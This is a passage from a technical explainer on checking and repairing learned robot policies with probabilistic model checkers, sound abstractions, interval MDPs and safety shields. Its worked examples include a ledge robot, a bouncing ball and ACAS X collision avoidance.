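2. Compute the risk with PRISM or MRMC, another probabilistic model checker.
3. Use COMICS, a tool for finding counterexamples, to collect runs that break the current target for the risk.
4. Change the Q-values along those runs so that the dangerous choices become less likely, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until COMICS finds no counterexample.
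5. Lower the target slightly and go back to step 3, until the target is below the required bound.

For step 4, Pathak and colleagues assume that a state is worse the closer it is to an unsafe one. They adjust the values using a method similar to an eligibility trace, a standard reinforcement learning technique that spreads a correction back over the steps leading up to an event, usually with less weight on earlier steps.

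The ledge example shows why the checking has to be part of the loop. In the table for a penalty of 8, the estimated costs in N3 are 1.8 for Forward and 2 for Away, and in N1 they are 4.572 for Forward and 4.18 for Away. Suppose a repair program adds 4 to the cost of the last action before a fall, 2 to the one before it, then 1, then 0.5. On the run N1, F1, F2, N3, bad, this raises the cost of Forward in N3 to 5.8, so the robot now takes Away there, as intended. But it also raises the cost of Away in N1 to 4.68, above the 4.572 for Forward, so a greedy robot now takes Forward in N1, and its risk is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

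The repair has made the robot ten times more dangerous. The next check finds the new counterexample, N1 followed directly by a fall, and the program adds 4 to the cost of Forward in N1. The robot takes Away there again, and the risk is now 0. Smaller corrections would have avoided the problem, but when a program repairs a large table, there is no simple way to determine in advance which corrections are small enough.

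The loop also cannot achieve a bound that no policy can meet, such as 0.2 on a ledge without the Away action. An engineer can check for this beforehand by computing the lowest risk any policy in the model can have.

### What repair costs

Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that changing Q-values after training could make the robot worse at its task, but report that in their experiments this was not necessarily so.

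The softmax robot on the ledge suggests one reason. With a penalty of 20 and κ = 1, it falls with probability 0.024. Most of this risk comes from taking Forward in N1 and slipping at once, which has probability 0.017. Adding 2 to the cost of that action reduces the probability of choosing it from 0.17 to 0.03, and the total risk drops to about 0.008. The average cost of a crossing, including the penalty for falls, also drops from about 4.57 to 4.31. Forward in N1 was already an inferior action, and the robot took it only because its choices are random. Repair lowers the robot's reward when the dangerous action also earns the most.

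Ideally, a program would find the smallest change that makes the policy safe. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella) describes how this works in principle. The program treats the chain's probabilities as adjustable, assigns a penalty to changing them, and searches for the change with the lowest penalty that satisfies the requirement. If only the choice in N3 is adjustable and the robot takes Forward there with probability p, the fall probability is 0.01p, so p = 0.4 meets a bound of 0.004. If the choices in all three near cells are adjustable, the formula contains the product of their three probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. This kind of optimization becomes too slow for large models.

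Pathak and colleagues prefer a greedy method that makes one local change at a time and reruns the model checker after each. This scales well to large models, but it can account for rewards only by rules of thumb. The final policy satisfies the bound in the model, but another safe policy may perform the task much better.

Repaired entries also stop being estimates of reward. If the robot keeps learning, each time it tries the action the entry moves back towards its old value, and the dangerous choice can return. Pathak and colleagues plan for such changes in their proposal for household robots. The manufacturer checks the policy before shipping, and the robot repeats the check whenever the owner recalibrates it or alters its behaviour. If the new policy fails, the robot repairs and rechecks it, and resets if the repair doesn't work.

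More recent work extends repair to learned controllers that no model checker can handle. Boetius and Leue (2024) repair an agent together with a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how dangerous a situation is, because the critic may wrongly rate a newly found counterexample as safe. Their method needs only some way of finding unsafe behaviour, even chance observation, but without a verifier there is no evidence that every failure has been found. On a small enough table, the critic is unnecessary because solving the equations gives x(s), the exact risk of every state in the model.

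### The iCub study and where the probabilities came from

Metta, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella also applied learning, checking and repair to the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), the robot had to reach for objects near obstacles. It learned in a simulator so that its early mistakes would not damage anything. Probabilistic model checkers identified unsafe behaviour, which was then repaired automatically. The study reports that the repair was highly effective at limiting the probability of unsafe behaviour.

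The same group later compared COMICS, MRMC and PRISM on real and simulated robots that had to navigate, handle objects and reach for them, in *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2016). These studies make a good case that the method is practical for a robot with a modest number of states. The group is fairly careful about how widely the method applies. *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014) limits its argument for automatic repair to robots whose state space meets certain restrictions, and Pathak, in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, describes the earlier test cases as "relatively simple and confined".

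However, the air hockey results have a more basic limit, because PRISM checked a model estimated from simulation. The learner had no model of its environment, so Pathak and colleagues built one by recording which states followed which actions in the simulator and using the observed frequencies as the chain's transition probabilities. PRISM's solution may be exact for that chain, but the chain is only an estimate based on the simulator's logs, and the simulator only approximates a real air hockey table.

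If the robot on the ledge tries Forward in N3 only a few times and happens not to reach the bad state, the chain built from those tries has no transition from N3 to the bad state. A model checker will then compute a risk of 0 for the table that selects Forward in N3.

The problem is worse if the table and the chain both come from the same log, because the check then repeats the training error instead of catching it. Collecting separate data for the chain, with extra trials of the dangerous actions, would make the check more independent, but any guarantee would still have to allow for errors in the estimated probabilities.

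### Checks during training

Model checking can also guide training. *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (Raviv et al., 2023) alternates between two checks on a Q-learner. PRISM computes the probability that the learner reaches its goal. After a set number of training rounds, a non-probabilistic model checker also tests whether the greedy policy extracted from the Q-table reaches the goal from every starting state. If the policy fails, the learner receives the counterexample as an expert demonstration.

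The paper doesn't explain how a path that violates the requirement can serve as a demonstration. A common trick would be to have the model checker try to prove that the goal is unreachable, because any counterexample is a route to the goal.

Raviv and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes that the robot must avoid. On grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, ordinary Q-learning had almost no chance of reaching the goal. The demonstrations improved its chances considerably, although the graphs of success rates extend only to 0.5. They checked the property of reaching the goal, so the study is mainly evidence that model checking can speed up learning and doesn't establish that the resulting robots are safe.

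The result of a safety check without probabilities can depend on whether the model includes the slips. If the model contains only the intended moves, a robot that follows the ledge table with Forward in N3 travels from N1 through F1, F2 and F3 to the goal. It never enters N3, so the check passes. If the model allows a slip at any time, the same check finds the route through N3 to the bad state.

The modelling step can easily go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Probability Models* (Arumugam and Alagumalai, 2025) is a small study in which a mobile robot was trained to find its way through six rooms with a 6 × 6 Q-table, and its behaviour was then modelled in PRISM. In the published model, the probabilities of moving from room 0 are 0.92 to room 3 and 0.866 to room 5, which add up to 1.786. Those from room 2 add up to about 2.73. The probabilities of all next states must add up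 to 1, so the model is not a Markov chain. Adding up each row before running PRISM would have exposed this error. The paper also gives the robot's chance of failure as 0.98, 0.0267 and 0.0545 in the same sentence. The tool and the general procedure are sound, but these errors make the paper's results unusable as evidence about the robot.

### Why check a table instead of computing one

An engineer with a good model could skip Q-learning and compute the policy with the lowest risk directly. The equations are the same as those for the risk of a fixed policy, except that they take the minimum over the available actions in each state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift, especially in robotics, towards computing policies that satisfy a specification by construction.

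The argument for checking a learned table is that the safety model can be much simpler than the robot's task. A model of the ledge needs to describe slips and edges, but not how much battery power each route uses or how long customers wait. The robot can learn about both from its rewards, while a policy computed from the safety model alone would ignore them. If the model covers everything that matters, including the rewards, there is little reason to learn a table by trial and error first.

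### How large a table the tools can handle

PRISM and Storm have no single maximum number of states. The largest example that Kwiatkowska and colleagues give is an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol, which involved several Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states each. Symbolic model checkers can handle models this large because they store repeated patterns only once, and a communication protocol has many of them. A learned table may have far fewer, because small errors in the Q-values can give neighbouring cells different actions.

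Without this compression, the program has to store every transition separately. At 12 bytes per transition, a chain with a million states and five possible outcomes per state takes 60 megabytes. A Q-table for the same states with five actions takes 40 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry. For a billion states, the figures are 60 and 40 gigabytes. A computer that can hold the table can usually hold the chain, or come close, as long as each action has only a few possible outcomes.

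Checking a Q-table should also take less time than checking a neural network policy. Gross and Spieker needed 22 minutes to check a neural network policy in the Avoidance environment. Without the policy, Storm built and checked the entire environment, with 1,529,185 transitions, in 2 seconds. Most of the difference probably comes from querying the network in one state after another, and looking up a row in a table is much faster.

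For larger models, a program can avoid building the whole chain. Brázdil and colleagues (2025) use learning methods to verify MDPs with both a lower and an upper bound on the probability, so the program can stop as soon as the bounds are close enough. Suppose such a program has explored N1, F1, F2 and F3 on the ledge, but not N2 or N3. It gets a lower bound by assuming that the unexplored cells are safe, and an upper bound by assuming that a robot entering them always falls. The fall probability is then between 0 and 0.19. This finishes the check if the requirement allows 0.2, but if it allows only 0.05, the program has to explore further. Adding N3 narrows the range to between 0.009 and 0.109, and then adding N2 gives exactly 0.01.

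With all of these methods, the number of states still multiplies as the grid gets finer. For a robot with two position coordinates and a heading, halving the cell width in each dimension gives eight times as many states, and halving it three times gives 512 times as many.

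## From a finite grid to a continuous robot

The ledge robot is always in one of six cells, but a real robot's position, speed and heading vary continuously. The real robot's Q-table lists one action for a whole cell, and the result of that action can depend heavily on where in the cell the robot starts. A proof about cells applies to the robot only if it covers every starting point in those cells.

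### Sound abstraction

A finite model made of cells is a sound abstraction of the robot if it meets three conditions:

- Every state that the robot can be in belongs to a cell.
- If action a can take the robot from state x to state x′ in one step, the model has a transition under a from the cell of x to the cell of x′.
- A cell counts as bad if it contains even one bad state.

Absolute safety then carries over from the model to the robot. Each run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the robot corresponds to a sequence of cells C₀, C₁, C₂, …, where Cᵢ contains xᵢ. In state xᵢ, the robot takes the action that the table lists for Cᵢ. By the second condition, the model has a transition from Cᵢ to Cᵢ₊₁ under that action, so the sequence of cells is a run of the model. If some xᵢ were bad, Cᵢ would be bad by the third condition, and the model would have a run that reaches a bad cell. If a model checker has shown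 that no such run exists, the robot never reaches a bad state.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) states the same result for shields: a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe on the continuous states inside them.

The proof relies on a Q-table having one action per cell. A neural network can switch actions anywhere, so Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, must first search each region of states for the parts where the network always outputs the same action. A Q-table doesn't need this search if each cell of the model lies within a single cell of the table.

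The proof covers only the moments when the robot chooses an action. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and chooses ten times a second travels 0.2 m between choices, so it could hit a thin post between two choices even if its position at each choice is safe. To rule this out, the model also has to treat a step as bad if the path between its endpoints touches something bad.

### The wall example

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall, and d is its distance from the wall in metres. The cells are 0.5 m wide, and each includes its lower end but not its upper end. The action Advance moves the robot forward by 0.6 m, and the robot collides if d falls below 0.

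A common mistake is to check each cell only from its centre, which can miss collisions that start elsewhere in the cell. In the cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m, Advance takes the robot from the centre at 0.75 m to 0.15 m, short of the wall. A robot that starts at 0.55 m would hit the wall, because Advance would take it to −0.05 m.

| Starting distance (m) | Distance after Advance (m) | Collision |
|---|---|---|
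| 0.75, the centre | 0.15 | no |
| 0.5 to 1.0, the whole cell | −0.1 to 0.4 | possible |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0 | certain |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 | no |

A sound abstraction uses the range for the whole cell, so it includes a transition from this cell to a collision. Splitting the cell at 0.6 m separates out the safe part, which is 80% of the original cell. The table needs a separate row for each part, because with a single row the robot would still advance from 0.55 m.

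Sound abstractions can also produce false alarms. Suppose the table selects Advance in every cell from 0.5 m outwards, and the robot starts between 1.5 and 2.0 m. Its first move takes it to somewhere between 0.9 and 1.4 m, so the model includes a transition to the unsplit cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m. The model has another transition from that cell to a collision, so it contains a run that hits the wall on the second move. No real robot can do this, because even from 1.5 m, two moves leave it 0.3 m from the wall. The robot can enter the cell only between 0.9 and 1.0 m, but the model doesn't record its position within the cell.

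A failed check on a sound abstraction can therefore mean that the table is unsafe or that the cells are too coarse. Splitting the cell at 0.6 m removes this false alarm, because the robot now lands in the safe part. Bacci and Parker automate this kind of refinement, splitting regions repeatedly to tighten the bounds on the risk.

### Computing the successor cells

The wall example needs only one subtraction. Robots with more complicated motion need a general method for finding every cell an action can lead to, and the method determines whether the result is a proof.

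Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every possible next state. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which Bacci and Parker use. If Advance moves the robot between 0.55 and 0.65 m, the lowest next distance is the lowest starting distance minus the longest move, and the highest is the highest starting distance minus the shortest move. For the cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m, this gives −0.15 to 0.45 m. The set may be larger than necessary, but it includes every next state that the equations allow.

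The way the equations are written can affect how much the computed range overestimates the true one. Suppose an action covers 60% of the remaining distance, so the next distance is d − 0.6d. The true range for this cell is 0.2 to 0.4 m. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of d as unrelated and gives −0.1 to 0.7 m, which includes a collision that cannot happen. Writing the same formula as 0.4d gives the exact range.

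If an action has a Lipschitz bound L, two states a distance r apart are at most L · r apart after it. An engineer can therefore simulate the action from the centre of the cell and add a margin to the result. Advance has L = 1, and no point in the cell is more than 0.25 m from the centre, so a simulated next distance of 0.15 m gives a range of −0.1 to 0.4 m. This range is proved if L is correct for the whole cell, but it's only a guess if the engineer estimated L from a few simulations. Some systems have no such L. When a ball hits the ground, its velocity reverses, so two balls in almost the same state can have opposite velocities a moment later if only one has bounced.

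Sampling simulates the action from several points in the cell and records the cells where the robot ends up. Every transition it finds is real, but it can miss others. Suppose a wet patch of floor between 0.65 and 0.7 m makes the robot slide an extra 0.2 m. Samples at 0.6, 0.8 and just under 1.0 m all end safely, but a robot that advances from 0.65 m hits the wall. More samples make a missed transition less likely, but no finite number of them can rule one out by itself.

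Reachability analysis and a valid Lipschitz bound can give proofs, while sampling gives only evidence. Even the proofs hold only for the equations of motion, so none of these methods will reveal a wet patch that the engineer left out of them.

### How well sampling works in practice

Researchers use sampling anyway because the alternatives can be extremely slow or unavailable. Brorholt and colleagues study hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes such as a bounce. For many hybrid systems, whether one cell can lead to another is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

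Their main example is a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in play. The state is the ball's height and velocity. Ten times a second, the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce, and it counts as dead when it is almost on the ground and almost still. Training with a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball produced a policy that was efficient but not safe.

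To build a shield, Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of cells and simulate each action from n evenly spaced points per dimension in every cell. They account for randomness by sampling it as an extra dimension or by using its worst value. They then solve a worst-case game on the grid to find the actions that keep the ball in play.

With about 900,000 cells and n = 2, testing found an unsafe run. With n = 4, the computation took 2 minutes and 14 seconds, and a million test episodes produced no violation. The test player chose at random among the allowed actions. Random play tests a shield well because a trained player might rarely attempt anything dangerous. But a trained player might also spend much more time at the edge of what the shield allows, where a missing transition matters most. The million clean episodes support a failure rate of at most about one in 200,000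 per episode, and only for the random player.

They also built a shield using JuliaReach, a reachability tool that computes a set containing every possible next state. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling with n = 4. The two shields largely agreed, and the one from JuliaReach was slightly more cautious. On the coarser grid of 900,000 cells, they could not show with JuliaReach that any safe strategy existed. The ball is a fairly easy case for such a tool because its motion between bounces is linear.

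Results for a voltage converter show why passing tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The converter has to keep its output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts. On a grid of about 310,000 cells, sampling with n = 2 gave a shield that passed all its tests, but with n = 3 or n = 4 the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. Extra sample points can only add transitions, so the n = 2 shield must have depended on missing some transitions that exist in the true abstraction. It may still be safe, because the added transitions could combine into failures that the real converter can't reach, but we can't tell from the tests or this grid. With a finer grid of 1.7 million cells, the algorithm found a safe strategy for all three values of n.

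The other benchmarks were a random walk against the clock, a car following another car, and an industrial oil pump. The pump took the longest, at up to 5 hours and 23 minutes for 1.1 million cells. In the car-following task, Brorholt and colleagues also compared training with the shield on against adding it only after training. The policy trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, about 39% below the 11,371 for the policy trained without it, which had learned actions that the shield then had to override.

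### Merged states and the Markov property

A bound on the probability of harm also depends on the probability of each transition, and when a cell merges many states, a transition from that cell may have no single correct probability.

Suppose the robot has just advanced into the unsplit cell between 0.5 and 1.0 m from a random point in the previous cell. If it came from the cell between 1.5 and 2.0 m, it is now at least 0.9 m from the wall, so another Advance cannot cause a collision. If it came from the cell between 1.0 and 1.5 m, it is now between 0.5 and 0.9 m from the wall. Another Advance causes a collision if the robot is closer than 0.6 m, which has probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The risk of the same action in the same cell depends on the previous cell, so the Markov property no longer holds.

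Leaving out a variable has the same effect. Suppose a table records the robot's position but not its speed, and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s and 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. In the cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m from a wall, a robot braking from 1 m/s always stops in time, while one braking from 2 m/s always hits the wall. The outcome depends on earlier actions that the cell doesn't record.

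An engineer could estimate a single probability from the robot's logs, but it would be an average over the ways the robot happened to arrive. If someone then changes the Q-table so that the robot arrives faster, that average no longer applies.

A safer approach is to give each transition a range of probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) defines an interval MDP as a simple type of robust MDP in which each possible transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The paper's intervals come from data, but intervals can also come from the geometry of a cell.

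Suppose that Advance moves the robot by 0.6 m with probability 0.9 and by 0.7 m with probability 0.1. The chance of a collision is 0.1 from a point between 0.6 and 0.7 m and 0 from 0.7 m outwards, so the interval for the part of the cell from 0.6 to 1.0 m is 0 to 0.1. However the robot got there, its actual risk is an average of the risks at the points where it might be, so it lies in this interval. A model checker that uses the worst allowed probabilities at every step therefore computes an upper bound on the robot's risk, even though the cells are not Markov.

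The intervals can be too wide to help. For the whole cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m, the interval is 0 to 1, because a robot closer than 0.6 m always collides. The interval for braking is also 0 to 1 if the table doesn't record speed. Splitting the cell by position would not narrow it; the table would have to include speed. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) uses interval MDPs for controllers that choose actions at random. It shows on a toy example that the number of abstract states grows exponentially as the allowed width of the intervals shrinks.

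Bacci and Parker use a slightly different method for controllers whose actions sometimes fail or execute twice. They split each abstract state into parts and suppose that an opponent chooses which part the system is in. The highest failure probability this opponent can achieve within k steps is an upper bound on the controller's real failure probability over those steps. The guarantee assumes that the environment is otherwise deterministic and that its equations are known.

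### The number of cells

Finer cells and extra variables both reduce false alarms, but they quickly make the grid very large. A robot's two-dimensional position, heading, forward speed, turning speed and distance to one obstacle already take up six dimensions. With 50 cells in each dimension, the grid has 50⁶ cells, or about 15.6 billion.

The Q-table alone takes 625 gigabytes with five actions and 8 bytes per entry, and the transitions take more. In the wall example, the states that follow from one cell usually straddle two cells. If the same happens in all six dimensions, each action can lead to 2⁶ = 64 cells, and storing the transitions for one policy takes about 12 terabytes at 12 bytes each. Sampling three points per dimension requires 3⁶ = 729 simulations for every cell and action, or about 57 trillion simulations, which take 1.8 years at a million per second.

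Changing the coordinates can make it possible to find a safe strategy where the original grid gives none. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system whose state always circles the origin, with a round obstacle in the middle. Every path that starts outside the obstacle is safe. But on a square grid with cells of width 1, a cell is marked unsafe if any point in it leads to an unsafe cell, and the marking spreads until it covers the whole grid. If the grid uses the angle and the distance from the origin instead, the circular paths run along the cells and the marking no longer spreads. They prove that a safe strategy found in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones.

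For the bouncing ball, the useful coordinate is mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a shield with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds. In the original coordinates, the shield needed 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds to build. Finding such coordinates usually takes some knowledge of the physics, but in one case study in the 2024 paper, the researchers constructed a transformation without it.

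The 2025 tool can also compress a finished shield. The shield often allows the same actions in neighbouring cells, so the tool merges those cells into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree.

| Model | Cells before merging | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

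Merging cells makes the shield small enough for a robot's onboard computer. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to construct the shield, because the tool has to build the whole grid first. Merging also leaves the allowed actions in every cell unchanged, so any error from the sampling remains.

Those errors may be harder to detect than in the 2023 study, because the newer tool samples outcomes at random from the simulator instead of covering them systematically, so it can miss rare ones. None of the 10,000 test runs failed. For the bouncing ball, with runs of 120 seconds, this puts the failure probability below 0.053% per run with 99% confidence, which means the ball could still go dead about once every 63 hours of play.

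Two settings in the tool can also violate the conditions for a sound abstraction. The first lets a user leave variables out of the grid, and the tool then gives them their initial values in every simulation. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make a shield unsound. For example, if the user leaves out a robot's speed and its initial speed is 0, every simulation starts with the robot at rest, so braking always looks safe. The second setting lets the user count leaving the grid as safe. This allows more actions, but the shield's guarantee then depends on nothing bad happening outside the grid.

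### ACAS X, a very large table

The largest studies of lookup-table controllers come from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its core is a table with a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation, much like a Q-table. Its designers computed the scores offline from an MDP instead of learning them by trial and error. The MDP included a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for alerting the pilot.

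A near collision here means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) states that a direct check would involve at least half a trillion cases and calls it infeasible.

ACAS X is harder to check than an ordinary Q-table partly because it interpolates. Between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the surrounding scores, so its advice can change within a region. It can even give advice that is not the best at any nearby grid point, which reading the rows one by one would not reveal. Suppose Climb scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, Descend scores 0 and 10, and No Advice scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, Climb and Descend both average 5, so No Advice has the highest score, at 6.

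#### Model checking a discretized version

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an earlier version of the system from its published description and used a probabilistic model checker of their own. The model covers the 40 seconds before the two aircraft pass each other, with one decision per second. A pilot who receives a new instruction to climb or descend starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second.

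The highest probability of a near collision from any starting state was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When the pilot always reacted at once, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou conclude that the vast majority of near collisions happen because the pilot reacts late or not at all. Most of the remaining risk in this model therefore has little to do with errors in the table.

They also found that the system may give no advice when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height and are about to meet. They traced this to the costs used to compute the table. From the starting states they considered, the probability of reaching a state where the system gives no advice despite a substantial risk was at most 0.3%. In another check, they found runs in which the system gives an alert, withdraws it, and then gives another. The designers had penalized immediate reversals,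 but not this pattern.

However, their model isn't a sound abstraction. It replaces the continuous random changes in climb rate with a few fixed values, and it treats an aircraft between two grid points as if it were randomly at one or the other. In the wall example with grid points at 0 and 0.5 m, a robot at 0.15 m would count as being at 0 with probability 0.7 and at 0.5 m with probability 0.3. The model may be a good approximation, but it gives no upper bound on the real risk.

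Von Essen and Giannakopoulou tested how the grid's resolution affects the computed probability of a near collision. The probability fell as they made the grid finer, which suggests that the coarse grid overestimates the risk, though they point out that this is not guaranteed. Refining the grid in height had a larger effect than refining it in climb rate, probably because the original grid's height points are 100 feet apart, which is also the vertical limit for a near collision.

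#### Proving safe regions without a grid

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) work directly with continuous states instead of a grid. For each piece of advice, they work out the region of states in which following it prevents every near collision. They prove this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and compare the regions with the advice that ACAS X gives.

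When the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the slowest climb that complies accelerates at a quarter of gravity until it reaches that rate, then continues in a straight line. Any other response that follows the advice keeps the aircraft at or above this path. The other aircraft is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet to the side of the path or more than 100 feet below it.

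For two aircraft flying level at the same height, the slowest climb takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. At a closing speed of 500 knots (844 feet per second), the advice is safe if the aircraft are at least 5,200 feet apart when the pilot starts to respond. If the pilot flies level for another 5 seconds first, the required distance rises to about 9,400 feet.

The theorem states that if the aircraft start in a safe region, and the system gives new advice only when they are in the safe region for that advice, there is never a near collision, however many times the advice changes. Jeannin and colleagues also extend the method to advice that is safe only if later advice can correct it, which exposed some unexpected behaviour.

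They compared their regions with the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. Each conflict gives the developers a specific situation to examine. It need not lead to a collision, since real pilots and aircraft may do better than the worst case, and it may reflect a deliberate choice to alert pilots less often.

The proof itself makes the strong assumptions that the horizontal velocity between the aircraft is constant, the other aircraft never changes its vertical speed, and the pilot complies within a fixed time. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. The 2021 work on ACAS X games partly removes this limitation by letting the other pilot make independent decisions.

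*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof also took hundreds of hours of human work, and it automatically generates an explicit formula for the safe region. An explicit formula is easier to compare with a table because a program can evaluate it without considering every future moment. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety proof for the original description of the region over to the explicit formula.

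The same approach could work for a robot's Q-table, and the comparison would be simpler because the table doesn't interpolate. In the wall example, Advance is safe at any distance of at least 0.6 m if the robot can stop afterwards. A program only has to check that every cell where the table selects Advance is entirely within that region. The cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m fails this check, but its part from 0.6 to 1.0 m passes.

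## Shields that exclude every unsafe action

When a table fails a check, an engineer can change its entries and check it again, or leave it unchanged and put a shield between it and the motors. For absolute safety, the shield has to block every action after which bad luck could force the robot into a bad state, however unlikely that is.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions. If the policy's action is in the set, the robot takes it. Otherwise, the robot takes an action from the set instead. With a Q-table, the obvious substitute is the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

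### Before or after the policy

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield sits before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield sits after the policy, passes on its safe actions and replaces the unsafe ones. The post-posed version also works with a finished controller that cannot take a list as input.

A post-posed shield needs a rule for choosing which action replaces an unsafe one. In the basic version from Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes other rules, such as picking a safe action at random, switching to a failsafe controller, or taking the safe action closest to the original one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with Q-table robots, and its shield simulates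 the next few steps and takes the action that does best in the simulation.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranking of its actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. A row of a Q-table is already a complete ranking. If the shield sees the whole row, both placements therefore give the same action:

π(s) = argmax_{a ∈ allowed(s)} Q(s, a)

The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" refer to the shield's position in some papers, and in others to whether it is active during training or only afterwards.

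### The safety game

A shield has to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. To find out how early a shield must act, they treat the problem as a game. The robot chooses the actions, and an opponent chooses the outcome of each action from those that the model allows. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Let W contain every state except the bad ones.
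2. Remove from W every state in which each available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.
4. In each state still in W, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

If Post(s, a) is the set of states that can follow action a in state s, step 2 keeps the states

{ s ∈ W : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ W }

Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm always stops. The final W is the winning region.

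In the ledge example, W starts with the six cells and the goal. Forward could send the robot over the edge from any near cell, but Away leads safely to the far lane, so the near cells stay in W. The far cells also stay, because a slip from them ends in a near cell or the goal. The first round therefore removes nothing, and step 4 blocks Forward in N1, N2 and N3. The only policy left takes Away in every near cell.

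Now suppose a crate stands between N2 and F2, so that Away is no longer available in N2.

| Round | Cell removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N2 | Its only action, Forward, could end over the edge |
| 2 | F1 | Its only action, Forward, could slip into N2 |
| 3 | N1 | Away leads to F1, and Forward could end over the edge |
| 4 | none | |

Only N3, F2, F3 and the goal remain. The robot starts in N1, which has been removed, so no absolute shield exists for this crossing. If a cell is removed in round k, unlucky transitions can make the robot fall within k steps, whatever actions it takes. A shield that checked only two steps ahead would classify N1 as safe.

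The lowest risk that any policy can achieve from N1 is now 0.01, from a slip in F1 followed by another in N2. The safety game doesn't distinguish this from a risk of 0.9, so an engineer who can tolerate a risk of 0.01 needs a different kind of shield. Even a tiny probability can make an absolute shield impossible. Suppose Away had a one in a billion chance of sending the robot over the edge on the ledge without the crate. The first round would remove all three near cells and the second would remove F1 and F2, leaving only F3 and the goal.

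### Shields that need a memory

On the ledge, the allowed actions depend only on the robot's cell, but other safety properties also depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

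The shield must track how long ago the valve last changed, so Alshiekh and colleagues turn the safety property into a small automaton that records this. They then play the game on pairs of automaton and tank-model states, which gives a game with 602 states. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate could add 6 litres. No single step from 94 litres would cause an overflow, but the controller might still not be allowed to close the valve when the tank was nearly full.

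### The two guarantees

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, name two guarantees a shield should ideally give. Strong safety means that every policy is safe when run with the shield. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that is already safe. For absolute safety, the shield from the safety game gives both. Alshiekh and colleagues had already proved this, calling the guarantees "correctness" and "minimal interference".

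Strong safety holds because, in every state in W, the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes are all in W. A robot that starts in W therefore stays in W, which contains no bad states. The shield always allows at least one action, because step 2 removed every state without a suitable one.

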